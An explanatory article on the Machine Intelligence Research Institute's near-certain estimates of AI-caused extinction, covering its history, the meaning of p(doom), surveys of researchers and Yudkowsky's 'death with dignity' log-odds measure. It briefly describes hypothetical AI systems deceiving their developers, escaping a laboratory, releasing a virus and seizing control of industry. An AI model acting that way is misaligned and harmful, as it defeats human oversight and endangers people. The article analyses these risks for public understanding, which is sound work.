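# MIRI's near-certain estimates of AI catastrophe and the reasoning behind them

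## MIRI and the terms its estimates use

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works solely on the danger that artificial intelligence far more capable than people will wipe them out. Since 2022 its two best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have said in public that this will almost certainly happen unless the world changes course. Many AI researchers consider the danger serious, but MIRI's leaders go much further, after years of trying and failing to solve the technical problem themselves.

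### From acceleration to alignment, 2000 to 2020

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), this aim rested on an assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky then studied how to make such an AI friendly to people, and he came to think the assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, which the field now calls alignment.

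From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mostly built communities. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory and AI, and the discussion site LessWrong grew out of them. The institute also helped run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI's published timeline, it took its present name in 2013 and concentrated on the mathematics of the problem.

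This work is called agent foundations. An agent, here, is anything that chooses its actions to reach a goal. Textbook models draw a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, with set channels for what it perceives and what it does. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, and MIRI's researchers wanted a theory that fits that case. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) singles out two products of this work, both a long way from engineering. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" derive the boundary between agent and environment instead of assuming it. Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider.

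In 2017, the money going into AI and the progress in the field made MIRI's leaders more worried that smarter-than-human systems might arrive fairly soon. They added a second, more practical research programme and kept most of it unpublished. Current AI systems are trained by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes small changes to an enormous set of numbers so that the system's outputs score better. The resulting systems work, but their developers did not design their internal reasoning and mostly cannot read it. Through the new programme, MIRI hoped to find a different way to build AI that would let people see how a system thinks and so align it.

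At the end of 2019, MIRI still reported steady progress, though it was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares and some colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory.

Soares said he did not know whether to blame this failure on MIRI's execution, flaws in the theory, or the difficulty of the domain. If the cause was poor execution or a flawed theory, an outsider learns little about whether somebody else could align an AI. Only the difficulty of the domain would also affect other people's attempts. MIRI was also small, and spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020.

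MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most of the proposals from other groups before they lost faith in their own programme, and they said in the same update that this loss of faith had not made the alternatives look any better. So by the end of 2020 they held separate judgements about their own work and the field's, and the later estimates depend much more on the judgement about the field.

A reader who replied to Bourgon's update disputed that slow progress on alignment implies doom. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same intellectual background. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, then made quick progress once their concepts changed. The reader thought alignment might go the same way, possibly within ten years.

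I think the best reply to this is one Soares had in effect already given in 2020, when he described the field as working under a deadline. His pessimism requires only that solving alignment take longer than building the systems that need it, even if alignment is possible. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate of the time until human-level general AI was nine years (the mean was 14.6 years, and one person said 52). On the median estimate, a breakthrough within ten years might come just in time or just too late. The ether story is good evidence that a stuck field can start making progress again, but not of when it will.

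### The people

When the best-known statements began to appear in 2022, Yudkowsky was a co-founder, senior research fellow and board member of MIRI, but held no management post. He became chair of the board in 2023. MIRI explained that his views already strongly influenced its strategy.

Soares headed MIRI as executive director in 2022. He had left Google for MIRI in 2014 (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, *Fortune*) and succeeded Luke Muehlhauser the following year (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director*). MIRI's *Our Team* credits him with most of the agent foundations agenda. He has been president since 2023, and he and Yudkowsky published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

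Malo Bourgon joined MIRI in 2012 after earning an engineering degree. He was chief operating officer until 2023, when he took over from Soares as MIRI's leader, with the title of chief executive. That year MIRI also moved its main effort from research to policy and public communication. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, helped write the announcement of these changes.

MIRI has no single view on AI catastrophe, so an estimate from Yudkowsky, Soares or Bourgon is that person's own rather than the organisation's. According to the 2023 announcement, the three disagreed enough about which technical research was promising that the board gave each of them a separate budget for it.

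### What the words mean

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the range of intellectual work that humans do, including science and engineering. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes that range as running from physics to handling social situations. A single system that could plan a chemistry experiment, write the software to run it and persuade a sceptical funder to pay for it would be a good candidate. A program that can only play Go is not an AGI, even if it plays better than anyone alive.

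A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The program AlphaGo Zero illustrates the margin in one domain: it began with no knowledge of human Go games and within three days played better than any person. A superintelligence would have a lead like that in weapons design, finance and persuasion as well. MIRI also uses the example as evidence that AI will not stay near the human level for long once it gets there. It supports that claim less well, because a program can play itself at Go millions of times in a few days, whereas a drug trial can't be sped up that way.

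Two recent uses of "superintelligence" differ from this one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an order under which US agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", without implying a higher level of ability. A bill from the same month, which Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so its use of the word is closer to "AGI".

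Alignment ordinarily means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. For example, a system that a company asks for a cancer drug is aligned if it tries to find one in the way the company had in mind. MIRI's leaders often mean something far less demanding. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that completes some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for perfect goals, mathematical proof or agreement on hard moral questions. He thinks people cannot use present techniques to build an AI that reliably does not kill everyone.

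Because this bar is low, critics can't dismiss the estimates by saying that MIRI demands perfection. But predicting that humanity will almost certainly miss a low bar is a much stronger claim than predicting that it will miss a high one, so it needs a stronger argument.

The estimates concern ruin, meaning either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the future's value, caused by misaligned AI. The book tells a story of extinction in which an AI escapes from its laboratory and eventually releases a virus. The other kind of ruin would occur if, for example, an AI took control of all industry and kept a few thousand people alive on a reserve for ever. The species would survive, but nearly all of the future's value would be lost. The size of that loss depends on what people might otherwise have had, and MIRI is more hopeful about this than its reputation suggests. Bourgon's update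 says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

Last, a research agenda is a programme of alignment work with its own method. Examples include training a system on human judgements of its answers, trying to read the internals of a neural network, and agent foundations. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, wrote an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. He asked of each whether the trainers reward the right objective, whether the system comes to pursue that objective or some other that happened to score well in training, whether a developer can afford the method, and whether the product performs as well as its rivals. That year he also worked on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. These methods look very different, but it is much less obvious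 that they would fail for different reasons.

### Probability, conditional probability and odds

In late 2023, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability of ruin. The question is incomplete without a time frame and a set of assumptions.

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that expresses how confident someone is in a claim. A commuter who has seen 30 out of 100 trains arrive late gives tomorrow's train a 30% chance of being late. No such record exists for superintelligence, so estimates about it depend on judgement and argument alone.

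The period an estimate covers makes a large difference. *The Problem* quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field: a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years and, from April 2024, a risk of more than 50% with no period attached. Hinton may have changed his mind or been answering a different question, and the figures alone are not enough to tell.

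A conditional probability assumes that something else is the case. Take a person (the numbers are invented) who gives a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 95% chance of ruin within that time if somebody does. Leaving aside ruin from weaker systems, the plain probability of ruin within ten years is

0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, or 57%.

If governments then sign a treaty that cuts the chance of anyone building it to 10%, the probability of ruin drops to 9.5%, but the conditional probability stays at 95%.

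Much of the public confusion about MIRI's position comes from mixing up these two quantities. *The Problem* makes the conditional claim that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present understanding and methods, the expected outcome is extinction. The book's "almost certainly" is conditional in the same way. In October 2026, a podcast host asked Soares whether he saw a more than 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years, and he said yes. That answer gives an unconditional probability over a fixed period. In the same conversation, as Gioino reports, he said that he did not think the outcome inevitable. These statements are consistent, because a person can be nearly sure that superintelligence built this way would cause extinction and still be much less sure that anyone will build it.

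Odds express the same information as a ratio, the chance that something happens against the chance that it does not. In symbols, a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Near certainty, odds show what percentages hide:

| Probability | Odds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 |

The step from 99% to 99.9% looks like less than one point, yet it multiplies the odds by about ten. Odds are also the natural unit for evidence. Someone who starts at 1 to 1 and wants to reach 99 to 1 needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. (Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of 2022 measures humanity's prospects on a logarithmic version of this scale.)

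Soares compares his confidence to that of someone about to watch an amateur play chess against the Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, who is sure Carlsen will win but not which piece will deliver checkmate. The comparison explains how someone can be certain of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. But confidence in Carlsen can be based on his past games, and there are no earlier superintelligences to examine, so confidence about them has to rest on argument. It is an open question whether any argument can justify the words "almost certainly" about a machine that nobody has yet built. If one can, it is also unclear whether it must show that each research agenda fails for its own reasons, or only identify a single obstacle that would defeat them all.

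## What MIRI's leaders and researchers said, and what each number measures

MIRI's leaders and researchers have given several estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe since 2014, though people often quote only one. The estimates differ in their assumptions, the period they cover and what counts as a catastrophe.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | Condition | Period | Kind of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
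| 2014 | Soares, in a newspaper's paraphrase | Only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI | None | None | Inadequate safeguards; no outcome named |
| After January 2015, later withdrawn | Soares, as he told Bensinger | A double-digit chance of success for humanity | None | None | Humanity failing to come through |
| May 2021 | Five MIRI researchers | 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98% | None | None | A drastically less valuable future, because AI does not do what its deployers intended |
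| April 2022 | Yudkowsky | "0%" and "0.1%", for humanity's chances | None | None | Humanity's death |
| July 2022 | Soares | ">90% likely" | None | "In our lifetimes" | Ruin from misalignment; misuse left out |
| 2025 | MIRI, *The Problem* | Extinction is the expected outcome | Researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods | None | Extinction |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, in their book | "Almost certainly" | The same | None | Extinction |
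| Before September 2025 | Yudkowsky, as a reporter recalls | "99.5 percent" | None | None | AI kills the reporter |
| September 2026 | Soares | "The most likely outcome" | None | None of his own | Everyone on the planet dies |
| October 2026 | Soares | Yes, when asked if the chance was over 50% | None | Ten years | Humans no longer around |

The leaders' figures all come from Yudkowsky and Soares, and none from Bourgon. None of the numbers has an explicit condition attached, and the two statements that do have one express likelihood in words. Yudkowsky's only estimate of how likely extinction is *if* somebody builds superintelligence is "almost certainly."

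### Soares's estimate from 2014 to 2026

The 5% figure from 2014 comes from the *Financial Times*, which paraphrased Soares instead of quoting him. As worded, it measures the chance of technical success. It doesn't imply that he put the chance of extinction at 95%, because people might never build such an AI, or a badly safeguarded one might not kill everyone.

Soares was more hopeful for a while. In January 2015 AI researchers met people worried about the technology's long-term risks at a conference in Puerto Rico, and he came away impressed by the cooperation and by how well some key figures understood the problem. At that point he gave humanity a double-digit chance. He told Bensinger that he later lowered it for two reasons: the political situation got worse, and he decided that those key figures had understood the problem less well than he had thought. Both reasons concern people and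 politics rather than technical discoveries about AI, so the changes in his estimate at least partly reflect his opinion of the people in charge.

In July 2022, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90% in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He left out misuse because he thought anyone able to clear all the earlier hurdles would probably be reasonable enough to handle the rest. The figure is an unconditional forecast, which already allows for ways of avoiding the alignment problem altogether, such as copying human brains into computers before anyone builds an AGI. He gave a long list of things that would all have to go right to avoid ruin. In a footnote, he answered "No" to readers who took him to be arguing from a small chance of an enormous harm.

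More recently he has used fewer numbers. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) quotes him calling the death of everyone on the planet the most likely outcome. On a podcast a month later, he agreed to "more than 50%", but that figure covers only ten years, so it is compatible with his "more than 90%". Somebody could put ruin at 92% over fifty years and at 55% over the first ten. Both of his figures are also lower bounds, so they don't show whether his estimate has changed.

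### Yudkowsky's numbers, and why he dislikes the question

Yudkowsky's "0%" and "0.1%" come from his "death with dignity" post of April 2022, which was partly an April Fool's joke. A few days later, Bensinger explained in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed that the post stated Yudkowsky's views honestly but that "0%" was colloquial. Yudkowsky has since said that the post was about shifting humanity's odds and never tried to give an absolute number (Raemon, 2025, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*). He seems to have thought the chance of survival was very small, without claiming to know how small.

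The most precise figure attributed to Yudkowsky is also the worst documented. *The New York Times* (2025) opens *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* with its reporter recalling that, when they first met, Yudkowsky gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter. The opening doesn't give the date of the meeting or indicate whether Yudkowsky was assuming that nobody stops the race to build superintelligence.

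In an August 2025 thread that Raemon reproduces, Yudkowsky complains that people trade p(doom) figures at parties the way they once traded guesses about when AGI would arrive. He wants a probability that depends on what people do. He points out that two people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of how ruin would come about, and that most people have never had the training that would make their number mean anything. Such training teaches forecasters to give 70% to things that then happen about 70% of the time. He regards his own estimates as rough log odds and avoids forcing his intuitions into that form, in case doing so distorts them. He thinks people mostly use the number as a badge of identity, like an astrological sign. He would rather ask them for the minimum policy they think is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

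Readers of Raemon's post also found that question hard to answer. They asked whose policy it refers to (a treaty, an American regulation, or a change of heart among the heads of the leading laboratories) and how much risk may remain before a policy no longer "prevents" extinction (50%, 10%, or 1%). The second complaint is a good one, because any answer to it reintroduces a probability. Yudkowsky's standard in *AGI Ruin*, a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, suggests that he would tolerate a good deal of remaining risk, but the question doesn't include that standard. Another commenter thought it odd for someone with such strong opinions on AI takeover to object to stating a bottom line.

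Still, he is right to demand a probability that depends on what people do. His own "99.5 percent" had no such condition, so it is the kind of figure he warns about.

### Bensinger's survey of 2021

A year before the "death with dignity" post, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). He wrote to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and reached others through OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four people replied.

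Both questions begin "How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future" and continue "will be drastically less than it could have been, as a result of". They then name different causes:

1. "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research?"
2. "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended?"

The mean answers were about 30% to the first question and 40% to the second, with medians of 20% and 30%.

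The first question compares our future with one in which civilisation makes an enormous research effort. Bensinger suggested picturing ten thousand top researchers who get 200 years of working time before AGI arrives. The second question also covers cases where no amount of research would have been enough. One respondent answered 20% to the first and 90% to the second, explaining that technical research was necessary but many other things also had to go right.

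Neither question mentions extinction. A future can be wonderful and still fall drastically short of what it could have been. One respondent found the wording confusing on this point and tried to give an answer between the two interpretations. Another, who had answered 50% to the second question, said the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow interpretation. Because one person's answer can change that much with the interpretation, the averages are rough indications at best.

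Bensinger later gave the five MIRI answers to the second question: 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He was correcting the idea that everyone on MIRI's research team put humanity's chance of success below 5%, which a single answer of 66% is enough to disprove. The most pessimistic respondent put the odds of disaster about 25 times as high as the least pessimistic one did, since 98% is odds of 49 to 1 and 66% is about 2 to 1.

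The five answers may not represent the 17 people at MIRI whom Bensinger wrote to, because people chose whether to reply and whether to name their employer. If the five were a random draw from the 17, there would be only about a 2% chance that all of them fell on the same side of the group's median, so the median would very likely lie between their lowest and highest answers, 66% and 98%. But if the other twelve all believed 99%, or all believed 30%, the median would lie outside that range, and we couldn't tell from the five answers. Five answers are also too few to establish that MIRI had two camps, one near 70% and another near 97%, because a smooth spread of opinion would often produce a gap like that by chance.

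Even a near-certain figure can depend considerably on wording. One anonymous respondent, who answered 98% and 96%, thought there was a large chance that the people deploying the AI wouldn't care what it did. The respondent counted the resulting catastrophe as unintended, and commented that the 96% might otherwise have been 85%.

In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations, including MIRI, would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to the first question in his later survey. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 researchers he could count, or 58%, did so. He attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field but admitted that it cast doubt on his original claim. However, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar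 questions had produced notably lower estimates than his.

### Three claims that share one number

A person who says "we're 99% doomed" may mean that superintelligence built with present methods would bring ruin, that ruin is coming even after allowing for everything people might do to avoid it, or that alignment research won't finish before somebody builds superintelligence. The same person can give these three claims very different probabilities.

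Take an invented forecaster who looks twenty years ahead. She gives a 95% chance that no reliable alignment method is ready when developers become able to build superintelligence. In that case, she thinks, there is a 40% chance that governments stop them and a 60% chance that somebody goes ahead with methods like today's. If somebody does, she gives a 99% chance of ruin. Leaving aside less likely routes to disaster, her overall probability of ruin is

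0.95 × 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.56, or 56%.

In 2022, Soares estimated the overall probability of ruin at above 90%. If a misaligned superintelligence were the only path to ruin, the chance that somebody builds one would also have to be above 90%, even if building it made ruin certain. So he must have been nearly as pessimistic about politics as about engineering, which fits his reasons for giving up his earlier optimism.

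Raemon recommends that anyone who states a p(doom) at least separate the probability "under present conditions using present techniques" from the probability all things considered. *Stop talking about p doom* also distinguishes the number a person's own model yields from the number they would bet on after allowing for mistakes in the model.

One of Raemon's readers objected that anyone who builds superintelligence will use the techniques available by then, not *present* ones. The reader argued that the conditional figure may therefore greatly overstate the danger, and that people will quote it as a forecast anyway. This seems right, within limits. MIRI's phrase "anything like present understanding and methods" is loose, and it can support a prediction about the real world only when combined with the claim that research won't improve methods enough in time.

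The claim about research doesn't by itself imply ruin either. In a comment under Soares's 2022 post, the reader titotal pointed out that an AI might do things its makers don't want without causing extinction. titotal also complained that Soares treated an early rogue AI's defeat of humanity as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. Bensinger replied with reasons to expect machines to surpass human intelligence easily. Whether or not those reasons are convincing, titotal was right that this step needs its own argument.

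### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, provides the longest-running comparison. It has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a version of its general question, which asks how likely respondents think it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered. The question has no deadline and isn't conditional on anyone building superintelligence. In 2023 the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the peer-reviewed report on that round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the variant of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

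AI Impacts collected responses to its latest survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the lower quartile at 1% and the upper quartile at 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. Few researchers therefore gave estimates as high as those of MIRI's leaders.

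AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) gives good reasons to doubt that worried researchers were more likely to answer the 2023 survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. A different selection effect may matter more in the newest round. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and according to Portfolio the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

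Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked attendees a slightly altered version of the general question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The paper on that event lists the self-selected audience as one likely reason for the gap between this result and the researchers' survey, along with the changed wording and the two years of AI progress since that survey.

Other recent surveys measure expectations of catastrophe or major risk rather than extinction, though news stories can easily confuse them with these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual. In that survey, "catastrophic" covers, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and humanity could survive many catastrophes of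 that size. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but this answer does not give a probability of extinction.

Doubts about whether anyone will build such machines probably explain only a small part of the gap between MIRI and other researchers. In the December 2024 round, the typical respondent expected an even chance by 2042 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, although the date was 2098 when the question was worded differently, about automating every occupation. Even someone who gave such machines only a 50% chance of ever existing, and ruin a 10% chance, would put ruin at 20% if the machines did exist (assuming ruin comes only through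 them), which is still far below "almost certainly".

In odds, the researchers' median of 10% is 1 to 9, and Soares's 90% is 9 to 1. To move from 10% to 90%, a researcher would need evidence that is 81 times as likely to appear if ruin is coming as if it isn't. This understates the disagreement, because the researchers' question covers misuse of AI as well as misalignment, while Soares based his estimate on misalignment alone.

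## "Death with dignity": survival measured in log odds

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He counted MIRI's own work among the failures, dismissed the best-known work of other groups in a few sentences, and argued that if one laboratory held back, another would destroy the world a little later. Because he thought humanity could not survive, he proposed that people help it die with slightly more dignity.

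One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI project whose managers receive a warning that their system may be planning to deceive them. They go ahead anyway, for reasons that sound sensible, and everybody dies. He considers this a more dignified end than one in which nobody had tried to build tools that could give such a warning. He views MIRI's failed research the same way, because if nobody had made a serious attempt at alignment, people would have died wondering whether one would have been enough.

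Yudkowsky defines dignity as a gain in the log odds of humanity's survival, so anyone who follows his advice is still trying to make survival more likely, even though "death with dignity" sounds like resignation. When an imagined questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death, Yudkowsky calls the idea ridiculous, because acceptance would not improve the odds. He only wants people to set their hearts on improving the odds, which they can succeed at, instead of on survival itself, which he thinks will almost certainly leave them disappointed.

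### Which parts were a joke

At the end of the post, the questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then advises the questioner to decide what to believe by working out what is true. Many readers were unsure how much of the post he meant.

In the comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger named two jokes, the title and that last answer. The title is a joke because a high estimate of ruin is not a strategy, and neither is a mental trick for staying motivated. He also went through several things that readers might take the title to mean:

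| Possible meaning | Bensinger's verdict |
|---|---|
| Most of the weight in MIRI's research leadership lies with people who think humanity's chance is very low, and MIRI will make decisions accordingly | Roughly true, and not very different from earlier years |
| Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success below about 5% | False |
| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity" | False |
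| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk | False |
| MIRI is committing itself to pessimism and will ignore good news | False |

Yudkowsky's earlier remarks support this account. In a discussion MIRI published in November 2021, he told other researchers that preparing for an unknown stroke of luck probably looks like "trying to die with more dignity".

A colloquial "0%" chance of survival could stand for many different numbers. Bensinger took it to mean a chance so low that even a lot of progress would leave it below 10%. He said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. One in 100,000 was much lower than his own estimate, but he could believe that someone held it. Both figures look like zero as percentages, but they are far apart on Yudkowsky's log-odds scale.

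### How the measure works

For a probability of survival p, the log odds in bits are

log₂(p / (1 − p)).

An even chance has log odds of zero. Each added bit doubles the odds, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point:

| Chance of survival | Odds | Odds after one more bit | New chance | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
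| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to even takes about ten bits. The first five raise it only to 3.1%, and the next five raise it to slightly over 50%. Reaching an even chance takes nearly 17 bits from one in 100,000, and 30 from one in a billion.

A graph of probability against log odds, measured in bits, is a logistic curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky thinks humanity is in the "basement" of this curve, where even good work barely changes the probability. He jokes that a project which doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" contributes one bit of dignity. The arithmetic works when the probability is near zero, because doubling it also roughly doubles the odds, but going from 40% to 80% takes about 2.6 bits.

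Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose schemes Yudkowsky dismisses in the post, disagreed with most of its factual claims but liked the measure. He thought it would help people with very different estimates talk to each other. For example, a research breakthrough might lower his own estimate of ruin from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would say it halved the risk and Yudkowsky would say it cut the risk by about 1%, although they may agree about what the breakthrough achieved. In log odds, the gain is about 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky. The measure separates how much a project helps from how bad things were to begin with.

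Another reader gave a reason to expect this kind of agreement. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some threshold T in time, and that our uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution with mean m and spread s. The log odds of success (in natural units rather than bits) are then

(m − T) / s.

Work that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds, whatever the threshold T is, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about T will credit the work with the same number of bits. This result depends on the logistic shape of the distribution. With a normal distribution, the same work adds more bits when the threshold is further away. The two will also disagree if they think different obstacles matter, since someone who believes that one obstacle would defeat every research agenda gives no credit to work that leaves it in place.

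### When bits and probabilities give different advice

If people know the starting point and how many bits each project adds, ranking projects by bits gives the same order as ranking them by probability, because more bits always mean a higher probability. If they are uncertain about the starting point, the two orders can differ.

Projects can rank differently when measured by the log odds they add than by how much they raise the probability of survival. In a hypothetical example, a new theory of alignment adds one bit if the problem is so hard that the chance of survival is 0.1%, and nothing otherwise. An improvement to current training methods adds half a bit if the chance of survival is 30%, and nothing otherwise. In the case where each helps, the theory raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points and the training improvement by nearly 8. For someone who considers both starting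 points equally likely, the theory adds more bits on average (half a bit versus a quarter), but the training improvement adds more to the overall chance of survival (3.9 percentage points versus 0.05).

The theory is the better choice by average bits once the gloomy starting point is more than a third likely, but by probability of survival only once it is more than about 98.7% likely. A person who is 90% sure of the gloomy starting point and wants humanity to survive should therefore choose the training improvement. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected more generally that it makes sense to back projects that would help if the situation is better than it looks, and that the logarithmic measure gives no extra credit for this.

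A different reader showed that the measure can also lead to inconsistent choices. A coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives an overall chance of 0.55%, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But someone who averages the log odds of the two results gets the equivalent of about 0.32% and should refuse the toss. Such a person might even avoid learning how bad things are, because the knowledge would spread out the possible odds and lower the average log odds.

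Yudkowsky replied with a gambling analogy. A gambler who expects many more bets should stake part of his money each time and try to multiply it, and should refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling his money and a 49% chance of ruin. Likewise, he argued, when survival is unlikely and no single project can make it much more probable, people do well to pursue gains that multiply the odds. He added that the long-term goal is to raise the absolute probability of survival, and that dignity is a short-term target for raising the odds from a very low level.

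The same reader raised an objection that applies to the first part of this reply. Anyone who expects to keep improving the odds should already have a higher estimate. For example, a surprise worth nine bits would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to about 34%. If there is a 1% chance of such a surprise, that alone makes the overall chance of survival about 0.34%, so the 0.1% estimate was too low from the start. But this inconsistency matters much less once Yudkowsky grants that probability is what counts in the end. Bits are then a rough guide for choosing the next project, and people should stop using them where they conflict with the probability of survival.

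Yudkowsky seems to have judged his own effort by the probability of survival rather than by dignity. In the post, he says that he worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, knowingly burned himself out to some degree, and now tries a little less hard. His reason is that effort matters more on the steep part of the curve, near 50%. That reason holds only if he counts in probability, because a bit of log odds gained at 50% earns exactly as much dignity as one gained at 0.1%.

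### Two rules for people who expect to fail

Yudkowsky uses the idea of dignity to argue that people must neither act on a comforting assumption they have reason to think false nor break ethical rules out of desperation.

People who make the comforting assumption that their scheme will work usually argue that if it can't, everyone will die anyway, so they may as well act as if it will. This has some merit, because people choosing what to do should give weight to the situations in which their choice makes a difference. Yudkowsky objects when they then stop looking at the situation they are probably in. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out easier than expected (a "positive model violation") and people were ready to use it. Nobody can predict what that will be, so someone who has relied entirely on one particular piece of luck will be badly placed to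 use any other.

Yudkowsky also observes that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume it away for the same reason, and few keep count. If someone relies on four independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold is 0.16%. He thinks that even if the argument were sound, it could justify only one such assumption in a person's life.

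Yudkowsky also steeply discounts plans that look good. If an AGI plan seems certain to work even to him, he gives it perhaps a 50% chance, and if it seems 40% likely to work, he gives it none. He defends this by comparing alignment with rocket prototypes and computer security, where things go wrong in unforeseen ways. The comparison supports some discount, but he offers no record of past plans to show how large it should be. A discount this steep also makes nearly every project look worthless in terms of probability, which is partly why he needs another way to tell good projects from bad ones.

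The rule against unethical acts rests partly on their indirect effects. Yudkowsky's example is robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Some people who reason from consequences immediately consider the insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, the damage to their cause's reputation and what would happen if everyone did the same. Others think only of the poor people receiving the money. He advises the second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

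Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to lying about how much hope there is, whether to keep people calm or to raise money. If good people lie, others can't learn anything from what they say and will have no reason to trust them when a real opportunity appears. He adds, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," because breaking his principles would achieve nothing if the world would end anyway.

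Yudkowsky's argument about trust applies at any level of risk, but his argument that an unethical act would gain nothing works only if failure is nearly certain. He concedes that there might be something to discuss if such an act really would save the world. Someone who put the chance of survival at 50%, and believed that one large deception would raise it to 60%, would need a different reason not to deceive.

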